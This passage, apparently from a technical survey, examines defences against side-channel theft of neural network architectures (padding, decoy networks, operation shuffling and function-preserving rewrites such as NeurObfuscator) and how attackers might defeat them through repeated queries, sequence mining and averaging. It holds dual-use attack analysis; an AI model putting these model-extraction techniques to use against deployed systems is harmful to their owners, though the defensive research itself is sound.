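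The smallest reading reveals even more. Each run has a 1 in 51 chance of no padding, so after 152 runs the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of having seen the true size at least once. The same applies to running times, because the shortest run has the least padding. However, measurement errors can make a run look shorter than it was, in which case an attacker might do better with the average or a group of the shortest runs. A service that answers ten requests a second provides 152 runs in about 15 seconds and 870 in a minute and a half.

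The attacker might not need repeated runs, because designers often choose powers of two for channel counts. If the attacker measures 281 channels and knows that the padding is at most 50, the true count lies between 231 and 281, and the only power of two in that range is 256. Shrivastava and Sarangi call this use of general knowledge about networks a side-information attack.

Raising the minimum padding above zero only shifts all the readings by a constant. In one of the paper's examples, a defence adds noise with a mean of 22,400 to the memory traffic of VGG16's first layer, and an insider who leaks that number undoes the protection. The paper cites Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about its design except the key. In an open-source framework, anyone can read such a constant without an insider's help.

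Shrivastava and Sarangi report that they broke all six published countermeasures they examined, using at most 60,000 runs, which they estimate would take 8 to 10 hours on a real chip. Their results warrant some caution because they present the attacks to motivate their own competing defence. They also study neural processing units, which are chips built for neural networks, and their attacker watches memory traffic instead of a CPU cache. The same statistical argument applies to other hardware, though the number of runs needed would differ.

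The defender can stop an attacker from averaging out the padding over repeated runs by choosing it once and keeping it. However, the layer is then enlarged by a fixed amount, and an attacker could copy the enlarged layer along with everything else. Another option is to remove the differences between layers instead of blurring them. *DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) does this by forcing all the layers to leave similar traces.

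### Separating a network from its decoys

Averaging also works on decoys, but it is harder because the attacker has to learn the rate at which the decoy adds convolutions. The single-convolution TinyNet added about 316 convolutions to ResNet50's 53. If its calls came independently at a constant rate, the number would vary from run to run by about √316 ≈ 18. An attacker who knew the rate could subtract 316 from the average count, and would need about 1,260 runs to reduce the uncertainty to half a convolution. The attacker could measure the rate while the victim is idle, but a decoy probably runs more slowly when it shares the processor with ResNet50.

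The order of the calls may be more useful to an attacker than their number. Hong and colleagues (2020) argue that an attacker with several queries could defeat decoys by frequent-sequence mining, the same search for repeated sequences that found the blocks of ProxylessNAS-CPU. In the trace of that network, which ran without decoys, one sequence of nine operations occurred eight times. It included three convolutions, each followed by a normalisation, and ended with an addition.

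Suppose the attacker records 20 queries to this network while a decoy is running. The nine-operation block then runs 160 times. If a decoy call interrupts half of these runs, 80 copies remain intact. The block has eight gaps where a call can fall, so a decoy with three kinds of operation can produce up to 24 different interrupted versions. The other 80 copies are spread over these versions, with about three of each, so the intact block stands out clearly. The decoy's own sequence may be frequent too, but the attacker can recognise it because it also appears between queries, when the victim is idle.

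This calculation assumes that decoy calls are fairly rare. The TinyNets of 2018 added between seven and thirteen calls for each real one, so hardly any run of nine consecutive calls in the log would belong to the victim alone, and counting sequences would fail. The attacker could instead align the traces by the start of each query, which DeepRecon can detect, and look for calls that keep occurring at the same point after it. If a decoy call falls into a given short interval in 30 per cent of queries, it appears there about 6 times in 20 queries, give or take 2. A real operation that always runs in that interval appears 20 times, or perhaps 18 if the attacker misses some. However, the decoys also slow the victim down, and if they do so unevenly, its operations drift out of their intervals, which makes this method less reliable.

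Nobody has published a test of either the defence or the counterattack with repeated queries. Dense decoys may be harder to remove than the 2020 paper suggests, but its claim that a patient attacker can separate them is plausible.

### How DeepSniffer copes with noise

The best measurements of how noise affects an attack come from DeepSniffer, the sequence model that identifies layers from GPU activity. In the preprint by Hu and colleagues, its average layer error rate (LER) rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, or about 16 mistakes per hundred layers, as noise increased from 5 to 30 per cent. The rates at noise levels in between were 0.09 and 0.12. Noise of 5 per cent had no visible effect, since the error on the same kind of network was also about 0.08 without added noise. The attacker achieved these results without averaging over several runs.

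The model still performs well because it uses neighbouring kernels to help identify each one. Its LER was 0.065 on simple networks and 0.104 on complex ones, compared with 0.18 and 0.5 for a version that classified each kernel separately.

Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) conclude in *NeuroUnlock* that noise in memory traffic adds little overhead but does not prevent the theft of an architecture. They think a defence should push the LER close to 1 or higher. That threshold is a rule of thumb, but an LER of 0.16 is far below it.

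These results apply to noise in the measurements of real kernels. In the preprint, the team added noise to the recorded volumes of memory reads and writes and ran no decoys on the GPU. Decoys would insert whole kernels into the sequence, which could reduce the model's accuracy more than measurement noise does. But a model that relies on context might learn to ignore a lone convolution without the usual normalisation and activation.

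Noise can also be more effective if the defender chooses it carefully. *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes AIAShield, a hardware defence for Nvidia's open-source accelerator design. It uses the technique for fooling image classifiers against the attacker's own model. According to the paper, this reduced the accuracy of the extraction considerably more than random noise did. The defender can also use an automatic search to find an architecture that performs badly, then steer the attacker towards it. A framework could in principle choose its decoys in the same way, but decoys optimised against one attack model might be less effective against another.

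### What a convincing decoy would need

To resist these methods, a decoy would have to look like a complete network, with pooling, fully connected and softmax layers as well as convolutions, in a realistic order and with realistic sizes. The convolutions of a TinyNet probably finish much faster than most of those in ResNet50, which would help an attacker tell them apart. The decoy would also have to start and stop with the victim, so that the attacker could never record the decoy alone.

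Whether the decoy should change between runs is less obvious. *InferNet* (2023), which presents an attack on GPUs, recommends changing it, because an attacker could otherwise identify the dummy work by comparing runs and filter it out. However, sequence mining exploits this variation, since only the victim's operations then stay the same. A decoy that performs the same operations at the same points in every query would leave sequence mining no variation to exploit. This defence would fail if the attacker knew which operations were fake, so the defender would have to choose a different decoy for each deployment and keep it secret.

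The most realistic decoy is another real network of similar size. An attacker might separate the two sets of operations perfectly and still not know which network is the decoy. With k equally plausible decoys, a blind guess is right with probability 1/(k + 1), but the machine does about k + 1 times the computation. Three decoys would reduce the attacker's chance to one in four and quadruple the computation. Even then, an attacker who wanted a substitute model could train all four candidates and keep the one that best matched the victim's outputs.

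An attacker who can see the data as well as the function calls can also spot decoys by checking whether later layers read their output. Shrivastava and Sarangi describe a hardware defence that added 784 dummy writes to the 1,568 real ones in a scaled-down first layer of VGG16. The next layer never read the dummy data, so an attacker watching the memory bus could discard it. A Flush+Reload attacker sees only function calls and can't make this check, so the same decoy can still work against them.

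### Decoys on GPUs

No published experiment appears to have tested decoy networks against an attack on a GPU. *InferNet* proposes, but does not test, two kinds of dummy work: kernels that do nothing and random matrix operations. It warns that they could slow the GPU considerably.

The attack suggests that the task would be difficult. It uses Nvidia's profiling tool to collect totals and averages for each kind of kernel over ten inferences, without recording their order. Shuffling or interleaving the kernels would therefore do little against it, and the averaging already removes some of the random variation. In a test with 60 known networks, one classifier correctly identified the architecture from every profile held out from training. Several classifiers were almost as accurate with only three measurements. One of these was the average duration of a matrix multiplication kernel, a type of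 feature that *InferNet* says cannot be disturbed without high overhead.

In this threat model, the attacker starts the victim's program under the profiler, so a decoy in a separate process, like the TinyNets of 2018, might not appear in the profile. The framework would then have to launch the dummy kernels from within the victim's program.

The attacker can also retrain the classifier. TensorFlow and PyTorch use largely different kernels, so a classifier trained on PyTorch profiles identified only 51.6 per cent of TensorFlow networks correctly, although it recognised the family in 91 per cent of cases. Accuracy returned to 100 per cent once the training data included both frameworks. If decoys changed the profiles consistently, an attacker who could run the same defended framework would probably regain accuracy by retraining on its profiles.

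## Changing the order of operations

Decoys and padding disguise a network by adding work. A framework can also vary the trace without adding work, because many networks contain independent operations that can run in either order. Hong and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the framework change the order for every input, but they did not test the idea.

### Drawing a random valid order

The framework first builds a dependency graph, in which an arrow leads from each operation to every operation that uses its output. An order is valid if no operation runs before its inputs exist. To produce one, the framework keeps a list of operations whose inputs are all available. It runs one, adds any that have now become ready, and repeats until none are left. *Ordering Chaos* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2020), a paper on running networks in little memory, notes that common frameworks and compilers already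 use simple algorithms of this kind. A shuffling framework would only have to pick from the list at random.

Picking operations at random from the ready list makes some valid orders more likely than others. In a module with four parallel branches of one, two, two and two operations, as in early Inception image classifiers, the lone operation comes first a quarter of the time. If all orders were equally likely, it would come first one time in seven. For a module like this, the framework can make the orders equally likely by shuffling a list with one branch label per operation. Irregular graphs need more elaborate methods. Huber (2025), in *Generating uniform linear extensions using few random bits*, cites one whose expected running time grows as n³ ln n for n operations.

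### How many orders a network has

A plain chain of operations has exactly one valid order, so a VGG-style network gains nothing from shuffling. In the four-branch module, seven operations could run in 7! orders if they were all independent. Each two-operation branch rules out half of these, because its second operation needs the first, which leaves

7! / (2! · 2! · 2!) = 630.

Modules in series multiply, so a network with nine of them has 630⁹, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵, valid orders.

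Shortcuts allow only limited reordering. In 12 of ResNet50's 16 blocks, the shortcut carries the input past the three convolutions on the main path unchanged. It contains no operation to move, so each of these blocks has only one order. The other four blocks have a convolution on the shortcut. The main path has five operations, counting convolutions and ReLUs, so the shortcut convolution can run at any of six points relative to them. The whole network therefore has 6⁴ = 1,296 possible orders.

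The two networks that Hong and colleagues attacked in the same paper would gain even less. The blocks of ProxylessNAS-CPU are chains with shortcuts that pass their input on unchanged, so its operations can run in only one order. MalConv splits its input in two, convolves each part, applies a sigmoid to one result and multiplies the two results. Its branches have two and three operations, which can be interleaved in 5!/(2! · 3!) = 10 orders.

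### Memory for intermediate results

Reordering adds no arithmetic, but the framework has to keep each result until every operation that uses it has run. *Neural Topological Ordering for Computation Graphs* (2022) gives the memory in use at step t as

M_t = I_(t−1) + m(σ_t),

where m(σ_t) is the size of the output of the operation at step t, and I_(t−1) is the total size of the earlier results that some operation still needs. The machine must have room for the largest M_t.

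Suppose two branches start from the same 1 MB input, and each expands it to 10 MB and then shrinks it to 1 MB. Two of the six valid orders finish one branch before starting the other, and memory use peaks at 12 MB. In the other four, both 10 MB results are in memory at once, and the peak is 21 MB.

On a small device, the order of operations can determine whether a network fits in memory. Ahn and colleagues examined one cell of SwiftNet, a network with irregular connections. Only 4.1 per cent of the cell's possible orders fitted into the 250 KB of memory on a small development board, and 0.04 per cent reached the lowest possible peak memory use. A defender could draw orders at random until one fitted, which would take about 24 attempts on average. On a server, the extra memory probably matters little unless many requests run at the same time.

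### Does shuffling leave exponentially many candidates?

Hong and colleagues expect shuffling to make an attacker's observations inconsistent, so that the attacker has to consider exponentially many candidate architectures. But the attacker's difficulty depends on how many networks could have produced the recorded trace, whereas the number of valid orders only measures how many traces one network can produce.

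Even when the attacker has only one trace, shuffling hinders some methods more than others. The team's reconstruction algorithm already tries every possible split into branches, so interleaved branches are not a new problem for it. Shuffling would hinder the search for repeated blocks, which the attack used on its deeper target, more because two copies of a block with parallel branches would no longer look alike. Shuffling does not change call counts, so the decision trees that recognised thirteen known networks from such counts should work as before.

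Repeated runs are a bigger threat, as they are for padding and decoys, but Hong and colleagues do not discuss them for shuffling. An attacker with many traces can compare the order of every pair of operations across runs. If two operations ever swap places, neither depends on the other. The orderings that never reverse form what statisticians call the intersection order.

The theory comes from Jiang and Nicholls (2024), whose *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* reconstructs the hierarchy among twelfth-century bishops from the order in which they witnessed legal documents. If the lists contain no errors and all valid orders are equally likely, the intersection order (the precedence relations common to every list) is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true constraints, and it converges on them as the number of lists grows.

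Convergence would be fast for a neural network. If both orders of an independent pair are equally likely, the chance that the pair still looks ordered after K runs is

2 · (1/2)^K = 2^−(K−1),

which is 2⁻⁹, or 1 in 512, after ten runs. Some pairs take longer. In the four-branch module, 18 of the 21 pairs are independent. The hardest to expose consist of the first operation of one two-operation branch and the second operation of another, which run in the same order five times in six. After ten runs, about one of the 18 pairs would still look ordered. After 50 runs, the chance of even one such mistake in all nine modules would be below 1 per cent, although the network has about 10²⁵ orders.

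This is a calculation, and no published experiment appears to have tried the attack on a framework. It assumes that the attacker can recognise the same operation in different runs. For the Inception module, a log of function calls would contain six convolutions and a pooling step, and the attacker would have to tell the convolutions apart by their running times or their numbers of matrix multiplications. Parallel operations of the same size would be hard to separate. Recording errors would also be a problem, because misreading the order once would delete a real dependency. To tolerate such errors, the attacker could keep the relations that hold in at least 95 per cent of a larger number of runs, or use a statistical model of the errors, as Jiang and Nicholls do.

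Shuffling may help an attacker who can collect many traces. From a fixed order, the attacker can tell that one operation ran before another, but not whether it had to. Partly for this reason, the 2020 attack could not determine MalConv's graph without checking the layer sizes. Traces in varying orders would show which operations are on separate branches. The attacker would still need the sizes to find every connection, because a shortcut past a few operations adds no new constraint on the order. The defender can prevent this leak by choosing one random order and reusing it, but the attacker then sees the same order in every trace, as with an ordinary framework.

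### Splitting residual blocks into paths

The 2018 paper by Hong and colleagues contains a related defence that creates independent work where the network has little. A residual block adds its input to the result of its main path, so two blocks in series compute

y₁ = x + F₁(x) and y₂ = y₁ + F₂(y₁).

(ResNets also apply a ReLU after each addition.) The second line uses y₁ twice. A framework normally computes y₁ once and stores it, but it could instead compute a separate, independent copy for each use. With three blocks, the third needs two copies of y₂, and each of those needs two copies of y₁. The first block therefore runs four times, the second twice and the third once, for a total of seven runs instead of three. The paper proposes running the resulting paths in random order.

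The team applied this to the first three of ResNet50's 16 blocks and ran DeepRecon on single queries. The last column below shows what four extra blocks would add if each contributed three convolutions, two ReLUs and a merge.

| | True value | Observed | Excess | Four extra blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions | 53 | 64.8 | 11.8 | 12 |
| ReLUs | 49 | 57.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| Merges | 16 | 20.3 | 4.3 | 4 |
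| Biases | 50 | 54.9 | 4.9 | – |

The counts of pooling, fully connected and softmax layers were all correct. The total error was 29 out of 173 attributes, compared with 2.3 without the defence, and the running time rose from 17.88 to 24.03 seconds, or by 34 per cent. (The text of the paper gives 28 errors, but the table gives 29, which matches the sum of the excess counts.)

The close match in the first three rows suggests that DeepRecon recovered the executed network almost perfectly, and that most of the "errors" are the duplicated blocks. Randomizing the order did not affect the score, because the score compares only counts. The order may not have varied in the test at all, since the paper's appendix lists a single sequence for the seven runs. If each block runs as a unit, the seven runs have 80 valid orders, but the copies of a block look alike in a log, so the attacker could distinguish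 only three sequences of blocks.

The defence added about 4 errors per extra second, compared with between 216 and 270 for the decoy networks in that paper. This comparison makes the decoys look better than they are, because an attacker can study them while the victim is idle. The duplicated blocks, by contrast, are part of the victim's own computation, and later operations use their results. However, an attacker who knows about the duplication could look for a block that runs four times with the same sizes and merge the copies.

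The disguise was also weak, because ResNet50 is still by far the closest match, among the thirteen networks in the paper, to the observed numbers of convolutions and ReLUs. Hong and colleagues did not run their decision trees on these traces, and they describe the protection as marginal.

Extending the method to more blocks quickly increases the running time. Splitting n blocks completely takes 2ⁿ − 1 block runs, which is 65,535 for all 16 blocks of ResNet50. Splitting five separate groups of three would take 36 runs, including one for the remaining block. If each group added as much time as the first, the total increase would be about 31 seconds, or 170 per cent.

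### Shuffling inside a layer

In research on embedded devices, shuffling usually means keeping the layers in sequence but changing the order of the multiplications within each layer. *CSI Neural Network* (2018), which describes attacks on small chips, suggests this as a countermeasure. It protects the weights against correlation power analysis, in which the attacker guesses a weight, predicts how much power the chip should draw when it multiplies that weight by various known inputs, and checks the prediction against measurements at the moment of the multiplication. Shuffling moves the multiplication to a different moment in each run, so the measurements at any one point mix many weights.

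Counting the possible orders greatly overstates the protection here too. According to *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026), 64 independent operations have 64! possible orders, equivalent to about 296 bits of randomness, but shuffling them multiplies the measurements a basic power attack needs by only about 64², or 4,096. That increase may still make an attack impractical.

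Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues showed in *BlackJack* (2023) that shuffling in software can also reveal the chosen order. The usual method, the Fisher–Yates algorithm, works backwards through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen earlier one or leaves it in place. The chip chooses the position by dividing a random number and keeping the remainder, and its power consumption during the division reveals that remainder. The attacker can then put the measurements back in order. Ganesan and colleagues moved the shuffling into hardware, which increased the chip's area by 2.46 per cent and latency by 0.56 per cent.

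*Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) fixes the leak in software. Its version multiplies the random number by a secret factor before taking the remainder, then removes the factor with a method that needs no division. The researchers tested it on an ARM microcontroller running a network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. An attacker could recover a weight from a few hundred power traces without protection, but not from 50,000 traces with it, although the weight's sign could still be recovered. The protected network took 4 to 10 per cent longer than an unshuffled one, and 0.49 to 4 per cent longer than one with ordinary shuffling.

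None of this hides the architecture. The team could see in the power traces of both versions where each neuron's computation began and ended, so they could count the neurons and layers. Puškáč and colleagues state that their countermeasure is not meant to hide these.

*PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) is a modified RISC-V processor that runs the iterations of a loop in random order. It starts at a random iteration and shuffles iterations in groups of four or eight, so that the program still reads neighbouring memory addresses together. A modified compiler finds the loops whose iterations are independent. PermuteV is not a framework-level defence, because it needs a new processor, but it shows how little overhead this kind of shuffling can add. It used 4.12 to 6.42 per cent more of the test chip's logic cells. Narkthong and Xu call the slowdown negligible because the loops contain no extra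 instructions, but they report no measured running time.

The test of PermuteV used electromagnetic measurements to try to recover 16 weights. On the original processor, recovering each weight took between 22 and about 1,100 traces. On PermuteV, an attacker with no prior knowledge of the weights recovered only the first one from a million traces. An attacker who already knew the preceding weights recovered ten weights with groups of four and four weights with groups of eight.

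Narkthong and Xu name the architecture among the secrets at risk, but their experiment covers only weights. They suggest that the random order might also hinder cache attacks and leave this to future work. Shuffling seems unlikely to hide layer sizes, because it doesn't change the number of iterations in a loop. Cache Telepathy counts the rounds of a matrix multiplication, and that count would be the same if the blocks were taken in random order.

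## Rewriting the network without changing its output

Decoys and shuffling leave the network as its designer built it, so an attacker who strips away the disturbance finds the real architecture. The duplicated blocks of ResNet50 in the last section were harder to strip away, because they were part of the victim's own computation. A defender can take that idea further and run a different network that computes the same function. Such a change is a function-preserving rewrite. If f is the original network with weights θ, and g is the new one with weights θ′, then

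f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′) for every input x.

The owner makes the change after training and doesn't have to retrain. Even an attacker who reads the trace perfectly then recovers the obfuscated architecture, g, instead of the original, f.

### Layers and branches that do nothing

The simplest rewrite adds operations that have no effect on the output. In 2020, Hong and colleagues proposed identity layers, which pass their input on unchanged, and branches whose output no later layer uses. Both exploit the assumption in the team's own attack that every operation in the trace is part of the computation.

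The team did not test this defence, but doubted that it would be enough. They expected a few such operations to add only a few hours to a reconstruction that had taken 12 processor-hours. Adding many would delay the attacker much more, but might still not make the reconstruction impossible. It would also slow every inference, whereas the attacker has to do the extra work only once.

A rough count supports their view. An attacker who suspects that two operations out of 60 are useless has 1,770 pairs to consider. With ten useless operations, the number of possible sets rises to about 75 billion. An identity layer has as many output channels as input channels, so the attacker can easily rule out many of these sets by ignoring every layer where the two numbers differ.

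Compilers also commonly remove unused branches, because they delete computations whose results nothing uses. To keep a branch, the defender has to switch off that optimisation or connect the branch to the rest of the network in a way that leaves the output unchanged.

### Widening a layer

The tool NeurObfuscator (Li et al., 2021) can make eight kinds of change. Six rewrite the network, and the other two alter how a compiler turns it into GPU code. Several of the six come from research on faster training. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) showed how to make a trained network wider or deeper without changing its output, so that training could continue without losing what the network had already learned.

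To widen a layer, the defender copies some of its units and divides the weights that lead out of them. Suppose layer i has n units and the wider version is to have q. A mapping g gives the old unit that each new one copies, so g(j) = j for the first n units, and g(j) is a random old unit for the rest. If W⁽ⁱ⁾[k, j] is the weight from input k to unit j, the new weights are

U⁽ⁱ⁾[k, j] = W⁽ⁱ⁾[k, g(j)] and U⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾[j, h] = W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾[g(j), h] / r(j),

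where r(j) is the number of units in the wider layer that equal unit j, including j itself.

As an example, take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂), y = 3h₁ + 4h₂.

For the input (3, 1), h₁ is 5, h₂ is 2, and y is 15 + 8 = 23. Now add a third hidden unit, h₃, with the same incoming weights as h₂, and halve the outgoing weight of 4:

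y = 3h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃ = 15 + 4 + 4 = 23.

For the input (1, 1), h₂ and h₃ are both zero, and both networks output 9. The networks always agree because h₃ always equals h₂.

In a convolution, the defender copies whole channels. To widen a 64-channel layer by a quarter, NeurObfuscator duplicates the first 16 channels. The layer then has 80 output channels and the next layer has 80 input channels, so both need more computation and look larger in the trace. Chen and colleagues add a little random noise to the copies so that they can diverge in further training, but a defender has finished training and can leave the copies exact.

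*ObfuNAS* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2022) describes a variant in which the new channels have incoming weights of zero. If the activation function maps zero to zero, these channels always output zero, so the weights leading out of them can have any value. ReLU meets this condition, but the sigmoid function does not, because it maps zero to 0.5.

### Adding a layer

Deepening inserts an identity layer U after an activation φ:

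φ(U ∗ φ(W ∗ X)) = φ(W ∗ X),

where X is the input, W is the original layer and ∗ stands for convolution. If U is fully connected, its weights form an identity matrix. If it is a convolution, each output channel has to copy the matching input channel, pixel by pixel. A weight is therefore 1 at the centre of the filter if the input and output channels have the same number, and 0 everywhere else.

The formula in *NeurObfuscator* swaps the 0 and the 1. If the filters are one pixel wide and three channels hold the values 2, 5 and 1, the correct layer returns them unchanged. The misprinted formula replaces each value with the sum of the other two, which gives 6, 3 and 7. Ahmadi and colleagues give the correct version in *NeuroUnlock*.

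The new layer has its own activation, so applying the activation twice must give the same result as applying it once. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) calls such an activation idempotent. ReLU is idempotent because its outputs are positive or zero, and it leaves those numbers unchanged. The sigmoid function is not, since it turns 0 into 0.5 and then 0.5 into about 0.62.

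Zhou and colleagues had this problem with swish, which multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In the added layers, they replaced it with a fake that calculates t = 1 + e^(−x) and returns x · t/t, which equals x. The fake uses the same kinds of arithmetic as swish, so they expect an attacker who times it to mistake it for the real function. They didn't test this, and a compiler that cancelled t against t would remove the arithmetic that makes the two look alike.

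Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using averages from training, also needs care. During inference it computes

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the stored mean and variance, ε is a small constant, and γ and β are adjustable. NeurObfuscator inserts its identity layer before the existing normalisation, which then works as before. If the new layer is to have a normalisation of its own, the defender can set γ to √(σ² + ε) and β to μ, which gives y = x.

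Skipping, NeurObfuscator's other way of adding a layer, places a convolution beside the main path and adds its result to the activation X:

X + U ∗ X = X, with every weight in U equal to zero.

The attacker sees a convolution followed by an addition, which resembles a small residual block. A compiler can delete an unused branch, but the addition uses this convolution's output, so the compiler will keep the convolution unless it checks whether the weights are all zero.

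### Splitting a layer

Branching divides one convolution into smaller ones. In output-wise branching, each part computes some of the output channels from the whole input, and the framework joins the results:

W ∗ X = concatenate(U ∗ X, V ∗ X).

In input-wise branching, each part processes some of the input channels, and the framework adds the results:

W ∗ X = U ∗ A + V ∗ B,

where A and B are the two halves of X. (The formula in *NeurObfuscator* has X in both places, although the text explains that the input has to be cut in two.) The tool splits layers into two or four equal parts.

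In the input-wise case, the framework must add the parts before it applies the activation. If the parts are 5 and −3, the correct result is ReLU(2) = 2, but applying ReLU to each part first would give 5 + 0 = 5. Adding in parts also changes the order of summation, so rounding can alter the last digits of the output.

Branching needs no extra multiplications, because the parts together do the same arithmetic as the original layer. It still takes longer, because the GPU has to start more kernels, read the same data more than once and join the results.

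### Making a layer look larger

NeurObfuscator also has two rewrites that target the attacker's estimate of a layer's size without changing the number of channels. Kernel widening surrounds each filter with zeros. If the filter grows from k × k to k′ × k′, and d = (k′ − k)/2, then

U[p, q] = W[p − d, q − d] inside the old filter's area, and 0 around it.

The framework pads the image by d more pixels on each side so that the output keeps its size. A filter enlarged from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3 needs nine times as many multiplications, and one enlarged from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 needs 2.8 times as many.

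Dummy addition adds a matrix of zeros to a layer's output, once or several times. The compiler normally merges small operations like these with the convolution before them, so the extra memory traffic looks like part of the convolution. Without merging, the trace would show a series of additions.

### Replacing pooling layers and shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues add several rewrites that NeurObfuscator lacks. One replaces average pooling with a convolution. For a k × k pooling window, the weights from each input channel to the matching output channel are 1/k², and all other weights are zero. Their paper sets every weight to 1/k², which is correct only if the convolution handles each channel separately, because an ordinary convolution would add the channels together. This rewrite would make an attacker's count of pooling layers wrong, whereas the decoys of 2018 left it almost correct.

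Similarly, the defender can use an identity convolution in place of a shortcut that passes its input on unchanged. The defender can also add false shortcuts between layers of matching size and multiply the data they carry by zero before the addition. Zhou and colleagues count no extra arithmetic for these, although the machine still has to read the data and perform the addition.

### Selective fusion

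One of NeurObfuscator's two compiler-level changes alters the number of operations in the trace without changing the network. (A later section covers the other, which modifies the schedules of individual operations.) The tool uses TVM, a compiler that turns a network's graph from a framework such as PyTorch into code for a particular device. TVM normally fuses a convolution with the normalisation and activation that follow it, so one kernel does all three. Fusion saves the time needed to start separate kernels and move intermediate results in and out of memory.

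Selective fusion limits how many subsequent operations the compiler may merge into a convolution. If the limit is zero, the convolution, the normalisation and the ReLU all run separately. The attacker then sees more operations, and the convolution looks shorter and reads less memory.

This change is particularly likely to mislead an attack model trained only on fused code. Li and colleagues trained theirs on such code and labelled only the convolutions, fully connected layers, max-pooling layers and softmax. A model that decoded the unfused trace correctly would output the same layers as before, despite the extra kernels. Any rise in the LER from selective fusion alone therefore comes from decoding errors, and training on unfused code might remove it.

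### What the attacker can measure

Li and colleagues consider only attacks on GPUs, although they believe the rewrites would also work on other devices. In a cloud, their attacker is an ordinary user of the same machine who downgrades the graphics driver to access its profiling functions. If the victim runs the network on a device that anyone can buy, the attacker trains an attack model on an identical device and then collects the victim's trace through a side channel.

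The team gave their simulated attackers exact profiler readings instead of carrying out either attack. There were three levels of access. The first covered the running time of each operation, the second added memory traffic, and the third added cache counters. At each level, the team trained five sequence models of different sizes on the thousands of random networks, making 15 models for each image size. To use the tool on another type of GPU, an owner would have to repeat the training once on that type.

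### The genetic search

The tool has to choose which layers to rewrite and how. Even for the layer sequence alone, each layer has about 40 combinations: five ways of branching (including none), each with or without deepening, skipping and fusion. For 18 layers, there are more than 10²⁸ possibilities. To limit further growth, the tool adds at most one deepening and one skipping layer to each original layer and never rewrites the layers it has added.

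A genetic algorithm searches this space, starting with 16 random sets of rewrites. For each set, the tool builds the rewritten network, runs it on the GPU, measures its running time, and gives the trace to the simulated attackers. The algorithm then pairs sets from the better half, cuts each pair's lists of rewrites at a random point, swaps the ends, and makes random changes to the offspring. These changes start large and halve in size every four generations. The algorithm removes the worst half of the enlarged group and repeats the process until the scores settle, usually after about 20 generations.

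The user sets a latency budget B. If T\* is the original running time and T the new one, the aim is to

maximise the mean LER, subject to T < (1 + B) · T\*.

(The paper prints "min" here, but the text makes clear that the search maximises the attackers' error.) A genetic algorithm doesn't handle strict limits well, so the team replaced the limit with a penalty. The fitness score is

R = mean LER / [ε + ((T − (1 + B) · T\*) / T\*)²],

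where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Because the penalty is squared, a network that runs under the time budget is penalised as much as one that exceeds it by the same amount. For illustration, if the original takes 100 milliseconds, the budget is 2 per cent and ε is set to 0.0001, a candidate with an LER of 2.0 that takes exactly 102 milliseconds scores 20,000. Another with an LER of 2.4 that takes 101 milliseconds scores only 12,000, although it is both faster and better disguised. Penalising only networks that exceed the budget would avoid this and treat the budget as a limit, as intended.

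Ahmadi and colleagues object more broadly in *DNN-Alias* that a defence designed only to raise one attack's error rate can't be relied on to stop others.

### What each rewrite costs

Li and colleagues timed the rewrites on single convolutions of various sizes:

| Change to one convolution | Operations added | Extra time for that convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise branching in two | 1 convolution, 1 concatenation | 21–27% |
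| Output-wise branching in four | 3 convolutions, 1 concatenation | 38–49% |
| Selective fusion (nothing merged) | 1 ReLU, 1 normalisation | 14–15% |
| Deepening | 1 convolution (1 × 1) | 39–89% |
| Skipping | 1 convolution | 70–130% |

Branching in four adds four operations with an overhead of about 10 to 12 per cent each, and selective fusion adds two with about 7 per cent each. Deepening and skipping have much higher overhead per operation. For skipping, this is because the added layer is a full convolution. It has as many input channels and as many output channels as the original layer has output channels, so it can be larger than the original layer.

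Deepening the network with a 1 × 1 convolution adds at least 39 per cent to the running time, even though the layer does only a ninth as many multiplications as a 3 × 3 convolution with the same number of channels. This is probably because the machine still has to start another kernel and move all the data through memory again.

The comparison on whole networks agrees with these figures. When the search was limited to one kind of rewrite and a 2 per cent budget, branching and selective fusion produced higher LERs than deepening or skipping. A mixture of all four did better than any one alone.

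### Forty-four edits for 2 per cent

With a 2 per cent budget, the tool disguised ResNet-18 so that the attackers' LER was 2.44, or 44 edits. The tool rewrites only some layers, so the overhead for the whole network can be far smaller than the figures in the table.

But this explanation is incomplete for ResNet-18. The network has 17 convolutions on its main path, and most do similar amounts of arithmetic. If each takes about 6 per cent of the running time, branching one of them in two adds 1.3 to 1.6 per cent to the total, and leaving one unfused adds about 0.9 per cent. A budget of 2 per cent would then allow one branching or two unfused layers, which is at most four extra operations, far fewer than 44.

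Running time on a GPU isn't exactly proportional to the amount of arithmetic, and the tool may have found some layers that take unusually little time to run. Some combinations may even save time, since Ahmadi and colleagues found in *DNN-Alias* that rewriting often reduced computation time while increasing memory access time. Most likely, though, the simulated attackers misread the trace, and the network itself changed much less than the LER suggests.

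*DNN-Alias*, which uses the same branching, skipping and deepening, provides some evidence for this. On four standard networks, the rewritten architectures differed from the originals by an average LER of 0.1, but the sequences that the attack models recovered from them had an average LER of 1.8, so nearly all of the error came from misreading. *NeurObfuscator* does not report the difference between the original and the executed network, so the share of its error that came from misreading is unknown.

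Misreading protects the owner only while the attacker keeps using a model that makes these mistakes. The effect also seems to vary between networks. When Ahmadi and colleagues ran NeurObfuscator on randomly generated networks, the average LER was 0.62, about a quarter of the figure for ResNet-18. The overhead may vary too, since their paper *NeuroUnlock* reports an average of 37 per cent on four standard networks.

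### Results for layer sizes

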